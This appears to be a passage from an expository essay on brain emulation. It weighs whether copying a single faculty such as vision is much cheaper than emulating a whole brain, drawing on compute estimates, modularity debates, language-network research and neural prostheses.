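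Schons and Sandberg therefore disagree less than their dates suggest. Schons gives an optimistic date but allows for a long delay, and Sandberg's midpoint of 2064 falls well within the period Schons allows. Schons's budget seems to assume much cheaper equipment, because he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices.

Djbinder largely accepts Schons's dates but thinks they refer to an emulation that is generic and frozen, meaning unable to learn. Schons does expect the first emulations to be generic, since researchers will have to combine data from many brains. An emulation could be generic and still be strong AI, but not if it were frozen. However, Schons lists plasticity among the things any viable emulation must include, so djbinder may have read the forecast too narrowly. If djbinder has read it correctly, an emulation that can learn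 would arrive later than Schons's dates.

More money could bring the dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and djbinder thinks spending on the scale of today's AI industry would make a real difference. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but others depend on handling brain tissue, and chemistry limits how fast anyone can do that.

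The memo also estimates how long emulation would take if another kind of strong AI arrived first. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets expect such AI in the 2030s. djbinder estimates that, even with its help, finding the rules would take 3 to 12 months, testing them on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4 months. These steps mostly have to be done in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months. Much of that time would be spent waiting for neurons to mature and for chemicals to soak into tissue, which even a very intelligent machine could do little to speed up.

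## The argument that one faculty is easier to reproduce than all

All these requirements are for an entire brain. A laboratory that wants to reproduce only the accountant's sight has far less tissue to scan and far fewer synapses to simulate, so its job looks much easier. Whether it is easier depends partly on what counts as reproducing a faculty, but mostly on how much of the work shrinks with the amount of tissue.

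### Ten faculties

Psychologists have no agreed list of human faculties, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives an unusually explicit one. It proposes ten faculties that a system needs to be highly capable across the board. It treats eight as basic building blocks and the other two as composites that combine several of the basic ones.

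| Faculty | What it covers | Example from the accountant's job |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the senses | Reading a receipt |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements and other outputs | Typing a figure into a ledger |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring the phone while adding up a column |
| Learning | Gaining new knowledge and skills | Picking up a new tax rule |
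| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Recalling last year's turnover |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Seeing that two totals can't both be right |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Sensing that a sum needs checking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses, switching approach | Scheduling work before a deadline |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular field | Tracing a missing payment |
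| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social situations and responding well | Giving a client bad news |

The boundaries between faculties are loose. Language isn't listed separately: understanding it falls under perception, producing it under generation, and picking up new words under learning. Vision is a branch of perception that ranges from detecting edges and colours to following the events in a scene, and includes understanding written text. So a laboratory trying to copy the accountant's "vision" might have a modest goal or an enormous one. The copy could find the edges of the digits on an invoice with few other abilities, but to understand the invoice it would have to know what a debt is.

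Burnell and colleagues classify what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, so a faculty on their list need not correspond to a separate part of the brain. They also expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some tasks that most people can manage, so copying a single faculty, however well, would not produce strong AI.

### Three ways to reproduce a faculty

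One way to reproduce a faculty is to copy the tissue that supports it, which is partial brain emulation. Another is to recover the algorithm the tissue carries out and write a new program that follows it, which is how brain-derived AI would work. The least demanding way is to match the faculty's performance by any means.

Even for a small skill such as arithmetic, matching the brain's performance, reproducing its procedure and copying the neurons involved are very different jobs. Engineers long ago built pocket calculators that do sums better than an accountant, without knowing what procedure the accountant's brain follows. Nobody could have told them exactly which neurons to copy.

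The claim that one faculty is much easier to reproduce than all of them can therefore be true of one method and false of another. It is clearly true of performance in some cases, since programs could sort photographs about as accurately as people can long before any program could do most other things. It is less obvious for the composite faculties, because a program that handled every social situation as well as the accountant would also need a good deal of perception, memory and reasoning.

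The claim could turn out to be mostly false for algorithms. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns in a fairly uniform way, a researcher who worked out how it learns to see would already know most of how it learns language, and reproducing the first faculty would take nearly as much work as reproducing all of them.

### The argument for copying tissue

Applied to tissue, the argument has three premises:

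1. A faculty depends on only part of the brain.
2. A smaller part costs less to copy.
3. The part will work by itself if something supplies its inputs and receives its outputs.
4. Therefore, copying one faculty costs less than copying the whole brain.

The premises about dependence and isolation are contested claims about how the brain is organised. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister thinks the function of the retina is fairly easy to specify, but regions deeper in the brain are too interconnected for anyone to give each a neat role.

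A weaker conclusion, that reproducing one faculty is no harder than reproducing them all, needs none of these premises. Anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy any part of it, if necessary by copying everything and ignoring the rest. The same reasoning applies to algorithms and performance.

This also answers the objection that the accountant's visual system might be very hard to run alone, because the builders would need a good substitute for everything it normally exchanges signals with. If building that substitute were harder than emulating the rest of the brain, they could emulate the rest of the brain instead.

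So reproducing one faculty is never harder than reproducing the whole brain. This doesn't show that it is *much* easier, because the same would be true if the visual system took 99% as much work as the entire brain. To establish that it is much easier, one would have to show that the work falls steeply as the part gets smaller.

### What a smaller part saves

Some of the cost of an emulation depends on the amount of tissue, and some does not. Let $s$ be the share of the brain that the builders copy, $V$ the cost of scanning and running all of its tissue, and $F$ the cost of everything they need whatever the size, such as working methods and the rules that neurons follow. The total is

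$$C(s) = F + sV$$

and a part costs this fraction of the whole:

$$\frac{C(s)}{C(1)} = \frac{F + sV}{F + V}$$

If $F$ is zero, copying 1% of the brain costs 1% as much as copying all of it. That figure rises to 50.5% if $F$ is half the cost of copying a whole brain, and to 90.1% if $F$ is nine-tenths.

Computing belongs almost entirely to $V$. The detailed model of a human brain needs about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second, nearly all of them for synapses, so a region with 1% of the synapses needs about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$. An H100 chip performs 67 trillion a second, which gives

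$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{17}}{6.7 \times 10^{13}} \approx 2{,}100$$

or roughly 2,000 chips instead of 200,000. With the shortcuts that reduce the whole brain to between 10,000 and 40,000 chips, the region needs only 100 to 400. A region of this size is a realistic target. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes, at somewhere between 0.3% and 3% of the brain's neurons. The visual cortex as a whole has perhaps 1% to 10%.

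The scanning work shrinks in much the same way. If 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year, 160 could image a hundredth of it in the same time. Schons, in the Asimov Press essay, expects the first human connectome to cost about a hundred billion dollars and later ones tens of billions each, because the first project has to buy the microscopes. A laboratory that scans a hundredth of a brain needs far fewer microscopes, so most of this up-front spending still belongs to $V$ rather than to the fixed cost.

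Building a visual system with a hundredth of the brain's neurons takes more than a hundredth of the knowledge of how neurons respond and change. *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, in Scientific American, describes the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's proposal that researchers compile a "parts list" of neuron types, model each type, and reuse that model for every neuron of the type in any normal brain, as engineers do with resistors. Under this plan, the work of learning the rules depends on the number of types, and a small region may contain a large share of them.

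Hanson argues in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* that emulation requires understanding only brain cells, which supports the same conclusion. Most of that understanding is needed before the first faculty will run, and later faculties largely reuse it, whereas in ordinary AI each further faculty may require new ideas.

Nobody knows how large $F$ is, and the result depends heavily on it. The comparison here uses djbinder's estimates of $4 billion for scanning a whole brain and $100 million to $10 billion for finding the rules, and ignores other costs.

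| Cost of finding the rules | Whole brain | 1% of the brain | Part as a share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $4.1 billion | $140 million | 3% |
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $1.04 billion | 21% |
| $10 billion | $14 billion | $10.04 billion | 72% |

In the top row, reproducing one faculty takes far fewer resources than reproducing all of them. In the bottom row, a laboratory with enough resources to reproduce the visual system would have most of what it needs to reproduce the entire accountant.

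The roundworm *C. elegans* is some evidence for a large $F$, because it has almost no $V$ and researchers still can't emulate it. But this evidence is imperfect, because some of the missing data concerns individual neurons. Schons thinks the central difficulty with small brains is getting enough data to set the models' parameters, or adjustable numbers. Even a single model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and a detailed one can have millions. If neurons of the same type differ too much to share a model, researchers will have to determine the parameters neuron by neuron, and the work will grow with the amount of tissue. The small project therefore keeps a big advantage in setting parameters only if Seung's resistor analogy fails to some extent.

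The difficulty also depends on which faculty is copied. The slow rules for how synapses change are probably the hardest part of $F$ to reproduce. The accountant recognises an invoice in less than a second, so a frozen copy of the visual system might do this quite well without those rules. It could still read familiar typefaces, but it would never get used to a new one. A copy of whatever supports learning or long-term memory would be pointless without the slow rules. Copying one faculty could therefore be much easier than copying the whole brain if that faculty is vision, but only slightly easier if it is memory, even if the two pieces of tissue were the same size.

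### From the retina to the whole brain

One can also reason in the other direction, from the computing power needed to reproduce one part to the computing power needed for the whole. The best-known example is the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of how fast a computer must be to match a human brain.

He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is unusually well understood and robot vision programs already did something similar. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he describes a million nerve fibres leaving the retina, each reporting on edges or motion in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

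$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions a second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him $10^{14}$ instructions a second for the whole brain.

This estimate is for matching the brain's performance, not for copying its tissue. It allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed efficient programs that would each do the job of a group of about a thousand neurons. Kurzweil drew the same distinction in 2005. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he estimated that emulating the brain's neurons would take about $10^{19}$ calculations a second, but that $10^{16}$ would be enough to do what its regions do.

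In terms of the formula, Moravec set $F$ to zero and divided the computing speed needed for the retina by the retina's share of the brain. Setting $F$ to zero is reasonable for computing speed, since a finished program has no rules left to discover. But the estimate works only if the retina is typical of the brain and its share of the brain can be sensibly defined.

The choice of measure alone makes a big difference to the estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that he first scaled up by the number of neurons and got $10^{13}$ operations a second. He later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is important for movement, is an even harder case because it has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass.

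That figure comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the fullest review of such estimates. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He calls Moravec's approach the "functional method" and finds that its estimates vary widely depending on which model of the brain part is used.

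| Program standing in for part of the brain | Operations a second for the part | Scaled up to the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detectors, for the retina | $10^9$ | $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output spikes | $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ | $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ |
| An image classifier, for a fraction of the visual cortex | $10^{10}$ | $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |

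Moravec's detectors leave out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating the path of moving objects, adjusting to changes in light, and signalling when an expected flash fails to appear. The neural networks are meant to reproduce the retina's actual output, and they need at least 10,000 times as much computation as his detectors. Carlsmith suspects that the networks are wasteful. One of them needs about $2 \times 10^{10}$ operations a second to process a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels. That is twice as many as an ordinary image classifier uses to identify the objects in ten much larger colour pictures.

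For the classifier, by contrast, the computing it uses is easy to measure, but nobody knows what share of the visual cortex does the equivalent work. For a middle estimate, Carlsmith supposes that classifying images takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's, and that a truly human-level classifier would need 100 times more computing. This gives $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations a second for the whole brain. He calls these inputs "very made-up".

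It is also doubtful that the retina is typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, its neurons have fewer connections, and signals mostly flow through it in one direction. Moravec answered that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina specialists told Carlsmith they were fairly comfortable scaling up from the retina to the whole brain.

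Carlsmith gives more weight to a different method, which counts the spikes arriving at synapses and allows 1 to 100 operations for each, with similar allowances for the neurons' firing and for learning. This gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. Overall, he thinks $10^{15}$ is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and he puts the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ at less than 10%. Researchers still use the $10^{15}$ figure, for example in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026).

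It is about 14,000 times lower than the figure for a detailed emulation, partly because a copy, like the transistor-level emulator that runs *Pong*, has to reproduce activity that a program written for the task can skip. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who doesn't understand Nvidia's V100 chip and might count one operation per transistor per clock tick. With 20 billion transistors and a billion ticks a second, they would conclude that matching the chip takes $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second, when it actually performs about $10^{14}$.

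Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that someone has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. When Moravec was a student in the early 1970s, his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, made a stronger version of this point. He held that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed only a few theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy was wrong about the computers, which ran about a million instructions a second and couldn't keep up with even Moravec's simple stereo vision. But when Moravec multiplied the computation needed for edge detection by 100,000, he estimated only how fast a machine he would need, not how to program it to reason.

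## Whether a faculty can be separated from the rest of the brain

Moravec could scale up from the retina because it has a clear function and signals mostly pass through it in one direction. Reasoning is much harder to separate from everything else a brain does. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that scientists could hope to understand perception and language piece by piece, but not reasoning.

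### Fodor's modules

Fodor thought that the systems that turn signals from the senses into a description of the world were modules. He called them "input systems" and counted language among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine typical features of a module in his sense, the most important being encapsulation. An encapsulated system can't use what else the person knows while it processes its input. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them.

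A system that draws on little information can work fast. People who repeat speech as they hear it lag only about a quarter of a second behind the speaker. In one experiment, viewers matched pictures to descriptions with 70% accuracy when each picture appeared for 125 milliseconds and 96% accuracy when it appeared for 167 milliseconds.

Fodor contrasted input systems with central systems, which decide what to believe and do. An accountant who wonders whether an invoice is fraudulent might draw on the client's spelling, a news story about a flood or a remark at a party. Anything the accountant knows could be relevant. The accountant also has to judge which explanation best fits their beliefs as a whole. An encapsulated system could not consult all of those beliefs, so Fodor concluded that central systems are not modules.

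Fodor thought this was very bad news for science. If every process can use all the available information, the brain has no need for separate circuits, and neuroscientists may find no distinct parts to study. He also thought that a successful science needs simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do as part of the whole. A laboratory would need such subsystems to copy one faculty. If Fodor was right, it might copy the accountant's sight but could not copy the accountant's judgement about fraud without copying most of the brain. Developers have since trained machines that reason, but they did so without isolating reasoning in a brain, so their success doesn't settle whether it can be isolated.

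Critics doubt that even perception works independently of a person's other knowledge. When a cough hides the first sound of a word ending in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle, and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Some other evidence is weaker. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one, but the difference disappeared when experimenters told them to report only how far away the target looked.

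The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that reasoning consists of modules too. To make this plausible, he lets a module use some outside information, but not all of it. His weaker condition is closer to what emulation requires, because an emulated region can depend on the rest of the brain if its builders can identify and supply what it receives. Speech perception that uses knowledge about oranges fails Fodor's test, but it might still run alone if someone supplied that knowledge.

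### Language as a test case

Brain damage can remove one ability and leave others almost untouched. Some patients can no longer recognise faces, others lose all colour vision, and a few can't see motion, although they otherwise think normally. Language is a harder test of whether a faculty can be separated, because it seems closely tied to thought.

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her collaborators find language regions by scanning volunteers with fMRI while they read or hear sentences, then strings of made-up words. The regions that respond more to the sentences are in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) call these regions the core language network. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* compared six versions of the test, including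 passive reading, comprehension questions and judgements of sentiment. The network responded more to sentences in all six, and its location hardly changed.

The brain's language regions respond little or not at all to arithmetic or music. But a scan shows only that a region is active during a task, and the task may not require that region. Patients with brain damage provide better evidence. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases of severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Some patients could still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and work out what another person believed.

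*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people whose strokes had destroyed much of the language network. Neither could name a single picture aloud, and one could write the names of only 2 pictures out of 60, but both could still understand events shown in pictures. In healthy people, the language network was active during that kind of task, so a network can be active during a task without being needed for it.

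Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, reject the idea of a self-contained language network. They find it implausible that such a network could be cut out, put in a vat and fed text, and still understand it. In their view, the usual test is circular because researchers use language to choose the regions and then find that those regions respond to language. They also argue that the network appears only when researchers average over many linguistic processes, which individually involve areas all over the brain.

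The charge of circularity is weak, because choosing regions that respond more to sentences than to nonsense doesn't guarantee that they won't respond to arithmetic. Researchers had to test that separately. The complaint about averaging is more serious. Fedorenko (2025) replied that each region contains tens of voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan, rather than the tens of thousands her critics mention, and that single voxels also respond strongly to language. She agrees that many areas outside the network contribute to language.

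The two sides agree that much of the accountant's brain may take part in reading a letter from a client. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the language network works out a shallow meaning, based on how people use words, and then passes it to regions that deal with minds, objects and places. Sentences with the same meaning produce similar activity in the network, even in different languages. But the network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to an ordinary sentence about walking a dog, so it doesn't seem to check whether a sentence makes sense.

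If this hypothesis is correct, an isolated language network could identify two sentences about an unpaid invoice as paraphrases but would lack the concept of debt. A laboratory could count a copy of that network as a copy of grammar and word meaning, but it would have to copy many more regions to reproduce the accountant's understanding of the letter.

Even the tissue specialised for language is scattered. In *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought*, Trafton reports on a search through scans of 772 people for language regions outside the usual areas. Using a looser statistical threshold, the researchers found 17, including some in the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Together they make up about 5% of the brain's volume. Three of the five in the cerebellum also responded to tasks that didn't involve language. The laboratory would have only a small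 share of the brain to copy, but it would have to take the tissue from many places and reproduce the connections between them.

### Shared tissue and brain-wide signals

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that evolution and learning put the same tissue to many uses, an idea he calls neural reuse. A region once thought to be only for faces also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, which textbooks associate with producing speech, also seems to be involved in recognising and sequencing actions. According to the Encyclopedia, Anderson concludes that most sizeable regions of cortex are involved in tasks from several domains.

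Some brain areas may seem to be reused only because the maps are imprecise. Fedorenko and colleagues think much of the confusion about Broca's area arose because researchers defined it by anatomy, even though it contains a small area for planning speech movements that is close to areas that handle meaning and grammar. Brain scans also can't show that the face region is necessary for recognising cars.

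Reuse is a much smaller problem for emulation than dependence on tissue outside the copy. If a piece of cortex handles both speech and gestures, a laboratory that copies it for speech gets some extra circuitry, which wastes computing power but does no other harm. A copy that depends on tissue left out of it may not work at all.

The best evidence on how far signals spread comes from mice. In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience laboratories, published recordings from 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task and recorded their brain activity with 699 probes. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a reward by turning a wheel to move the pattern to the centre. For long stretches of trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, so the mouse could also use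 its expectation of where the pattern would appear.

Signals about the pattern appeared briefly in the classic visual areas, then spread to areas in the midbrain and hindbrain that also carried signals about the mouse's choice. This part of the result fits a fairly localised visual system. But activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, and responses to the reward were also widespread, though less so.

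An area can carry signals about a movement without helping to produce it, just as some transistors in the 6502 chip followed the brightness of a pixel they didn't control. Researchers have to silence areas to find out which ones the task needs. Even if vision depends on only a few areas, the recordings suggest that those areas normally work amid signals about what the animal is doing and what it has just received, so running a visual area alone may be difficult.

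### What a region loses when it is cut out

Suppose the laboratory copies the accountant's visual regions perfectly. In the living brain, those regions received signals from the eyes and also from other parts of the cortex, including signals about where the accountant was paying attention and what was likely to appear next. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, relayed signals to and between them. Damage to the thalamus can disrupt a faculty even when the cortex is intact. *Fronto-thalamic networks and the left ventral thalamic nuclei play a key role* reports that, in people with aphasia after thalamic strokes, the lesions responsible had their strongest connections to Broca's area. A laboratory that copied only the language areas of the cortex would leave out tissue that language needs.

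The copied regions would also lose their supply of neuromodulators. Small groups of neurons deep in the brain send noradrenaline, acetylcholine and other such chemicals to large areas of cortex, which helps keep the cortex awake. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting one hemisphere while leaving it in the skull with its blood supply. The disconnected cortex then produces slow waves like those of deep sleep, even when the patient is awake. It still has its neurons and local wiring, so even a perfect copy of a region might produce these slow waves.

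If the copy is to learn, it also needs teaching signals. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, and their signals influence which synapses strengthen. The cerebellum receives signals about errors in movement through a separate set of fibres. An emulated region with the right rules for plasticity could still learn nothing useful without these signals.

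Some of these inputs may be easy to replace. A frozen visual system that only has to read printed invoices needs no teaching signals, and its builders could perhaps fix its neuromodulators at the levels found in an alert person. Signals from other regions are harder to replace. The builders could record them while the accountant reads an invoice and play the recording to the copy, but the recording would suit only that invoice and wouldn't change in response to what the copy does. In a living brain, the visual regions might send signals about a smudged figure, other regions might send back signals indicating that it is probably a 7, and the visual regions might then process the figure again.

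The builders would therefore need a model of the rest of the brain that responded suitably to the faculty's signals. The model could be crude if the faculty mostly passes signals forwards. For the accountant's judgement about fraud, it would have to supply knowledge of people, money and the law, and might amount to most of an emulated accountant. At most, the builders would have to emulate the whole of the rest of the brain, but for central reasoning they might have to emulate nearly that much.

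### Koene's smaller boxes

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, wants to divide the brain much more finely. In *Toward Tractable AGI*, Koene (2012) treats each piece as a "black box" and looks for the rule that turns its inputs into outputs, which engineers call system identification. A piece might be a neuron or one compartment of a neuron, and the people building the emulation don't have to know what it contributes to thought.

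One general way to write the rule is a Volterra series. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the recent inputs to a box. Its output is

$$f(x) = H_0x + H_1x + H_2x + \dots$$

where each term after the constant $H_0x$ has the form

$$H_n x = \sum_{i_1=1}^{m} \cdots \sum_{i_n=1}^{m} h^{(n)}_{i_1 \dots i_n}\, x_{i_1} \cdots x_{i_n}$$

The $H_1$ term adds up the separate effects of the inputs. The $H_2$ term covers pairs, such as two spikes whose combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers have to find the coefficients $h$ from recordings, with $m^2$ coefficients for pairs and $m^3$ for triples.

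The number of coefficients quickly becomes unmanageable for a large box. If a region has 1,000 input lines and 1,000 outputs, and each output depends on the last 100 time steps, then $m$ is 100,000. The pairs alone need $10^{10}$ coefficients for each output, or $10^{13}$ in total. But if a wiring diagram shows that the region consists of 1,000 small boxes, each with ten inputs and one output, then $m$ is only 1,000 for each box. The pairs then need a million coefficients per box, or $10^9$ in total, 10,000 times fewer.

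To use this shortcut, researchers have to choose suitable boxes, record enough inputs and outputs at each one, and know every relevant path between them. Koene expects the connectome to show most of the paths. He assumes for now that spikes carry most of the information, so a model that predicts them accurately enough is a good emulation. He says this needs testing, because other brain cells might matter, neurons can affect each other through electric fields, and some transmitters diffuse through the surrounding fluid. The oxytocin neurons that Byrnes describes would be a difficult case, because a wiring diagram would show them as unconnected boxes.

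The recordings also have to be nearly as fine as the boxes. If an electrode picks up the combined activity of fifty boxes, many different settings could explain what it records. The rules may also change during the measurements, because the brain is learning. Koene wants models to include the mechanisms of memory, but a scan of dead tissue doesn't show most of them.

In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Koene criticised the 2008 roadmap for concentrating on scanning and neglecting system identification. He suggested an experiment in which researchers divide a small piece of tissue into boxes, identify each one, and check whether the boxes together do what the tissue did. He recommended using a retina or a very small animal, because the result is hard to check for a piece of brain whose function is unknown. He was less sure about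 *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons differ so much from one another that he compared them to separate brain regions.

Koene has some reason for optimism. He argues that brains do a lot to make their signals predictable, for example by sending spikes in bursts and using many neurons for the same message, because otherwise their regions couldn't work together. Theodore Berger's group has already used the Volterra method in an implant that substitutes for part of the hippocampus.

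The method is better suited to modelling a whole brain than to separating out one faculty. In a whole-brain model, each box gets its inputs from other boxes, and only the body and its surroundings are outside the model. If only the visual system is modelled, the boxes at its edge still need signals from regions that nobody has modelled.

### One learning algorithm for the whole cortex

Even if builders can supply those signals, copying one faculty may save less work than it seems. In 1978, the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On his view, one area handles vision and another hearing mainly because they receive different inputs. Byrnes has a similar view of how the cortex learns. If they are right, working out how one area learns would also explain most of how the others learn.

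A general learning algorithm can produce specialised regions if they differ in their connections and experience, so evidence for localisation doesn't rule out such an algorithm. For example, people who learn to read develop a patch of visual cortex that specialises in written words, in roughly the same place from one person to the next. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, which is too short for evolution to have produced a reading area.

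The objection has much more force against copying the ability to learn than against copying what someone has already learned.

| | Copy of a trained faculty | Copy of the ability to acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| What the builders copy | An adult's wiring and synaptic strengths in the relevant regions | The learning rules and a rough version of the starting wiring |
| Slow rules for plasticity | Needed only if the copy must keep learning | Essential |
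| Teaching signals | Needed only if the copy must keep learning | Essential |
| Training afterwards | Little or none | Possibly years of experience |
| Help with other faculties | Working methods and models of neurons | Most of what other cortical faculties need, if the cortex is uniform |

A scan of the accountant's visual regions would capture decades of practice at reading invoices, but the accountant's grammar is mostly stored elsewhere. Copying both would require scanning more tissue, so copying one trained faculty could still take much less work than copying all of them. A laboratory that copied the ability to learn would save far less work by stopping at vision, since it would already have done the hardest part of copying the other faculties.

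Training the copy might cost far less than the $100 million to $10 billion for finding the rules. At djbinder's top speed, five times that of a human brain, five years of visual experience would take one year. If a region with 1% of the synapses costs 1% of djbinder's $40,000 an hour, a year of computing would cost about $3.5 million. This assumes that the laboratory can supply the right teaching signals all year.

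In the best-known experiments in favour of uniformity, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected signals from newborn ferrets' eyes into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and the animals could use it to see. But they saw less sharply with it than normal ferrets do, and its map of angles was less orderly. This suggests that the areas share much of their learning machinery but have some built-in differences.

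*Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a person born without a left temporal lobe. This person learned language well using the right hemisphere, so the cortex is flexible enough to develop language in an unusual place. But the left frontal lobe, though intact, did not develop its usual language areas. A piece of cortex with the right learning algorithm may therefore still not acquire a faculty without the right partner regions, which is another instance of the boundary problem.

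Anatomy also counts against strict uniformity. Most of the cortex has six layers, but the fourth is thick in the primary visual cortex and barely visible in the motor cortex, and the mix of cell types varies between areas. Fodor thought that modules depended heavily on innate structure, partly because children learn language on a regular schedule, with single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24. But a general learning algorithm could produce the same schedule, since most children hear plenty of speech and their brains mature at similar rates. None of this shows how much the learning rules differ between areas, and researchers can't yet measure those rules in a living brain well enough to compare them.

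A uniform cortex would still not provide every faculty. The surgery that damaged Henry Molaison's memory removed much of his hippocampus on both sides but left most of his cortex intact. Motivation depends heavily on the hypothalamus and other older regions, which even Byrnes considers far from uniform. He describes a few thousand small groups of neurons with separate functions, such as tracking loneliness, and estimates that researchers work out about ten a year.

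## Parts of nervous systems that have been copied

Researchers have built working models of several parts of nervous systems, or substitutes for them. These show how well a part can work without the tissue around it. Most of the parts are close to the senses, where the inputs and correct outputs are fairly clear.

### Hearing and sight

The cochlear implant is by far the most successful substitute. In a healthy inner ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn vibrations into signals for the auditory nerve, and each cell responds best to a particular pitch. Many deaf people have lost hair cells but still have a working nerve. An implant splits the sound from a microphone into frequency bands, measures the loudness of each, and stimulates the nerve at places that correspond to those pitches, using a row of electrodes, usually 12 to 22. Surgeons have fitted more than a million implants. Many people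 who lost their hearing as adults can use one to follow speech in a quiet room without lip-reading, though most find music and noisy restaurants difficult.

An implant reproduces almost none of the ear's internal workings, so it is a crude simulation. It supports Hanson's claim that engineers can replace a biological signal processor without copying its physical detail. But the signal is so coarse that users often need months of practice to make good sense of it. Their brains also do the harder task of turning sounds into words, and a faculty copied into software would have no living brain to compensate for its faults.

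The retina is harder to replace because it processes an image before sending anything to the brain. The Argus II, an early retinal implant, had 60 electrodes, and its users mostly saw spots of light and rough shapes. In 2012, the neuroscientists Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath tried to reproduce the retina's code in mice. They recorded how healthy ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, responded to images, and fitted equations that turned an image into a similar pattern of spikes. They then used gene therapy to make the ganglion cells of blind mice sensitive to light, and flashed the calculated patterns at them. The cells fired much as they would in a sighted mouse, and the mice's eyes followed moving stripes. Without the code, the same gene therapy didn't let the mice follow the stripes.

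This is also a simulation, because the equations replace several layers of retinal cells without representing each cell. It is a much better simulation than the cochlear implant because it sends the brain something close to the normal signal.

### A memory device for the hippocampus

A sensory implant takes in light or sound, but a memory implant has brain tissue at both ends. Its designers therefore have to work out what the signals from one region should become by the time they reach the next, as *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains. Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and their colleagues have spent more than twenty years on this problem in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events.

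In the hippocampus, signals pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. Berger's group fits equations that predict the spikes in CA1 from the spikes in CA3. This applies Koene's black-box method to a real circuit. A chip can then record from CA3, calculate which spikes CA1 should produce, and stimulate CA1 to produce them.

The closest test of a true replacement was in rats. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, a review of this research, the group used chemicals to damage the connection between CA3 and CA1 in rats trained on a memory task. The rats then succeeded less than 50% of the time, but over 90% of the time when the chip bridged the damaged connection. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that stimulation patterns from trained rats improved the performance of untrained ones. At least some of the code may therefore be similar in different brains.

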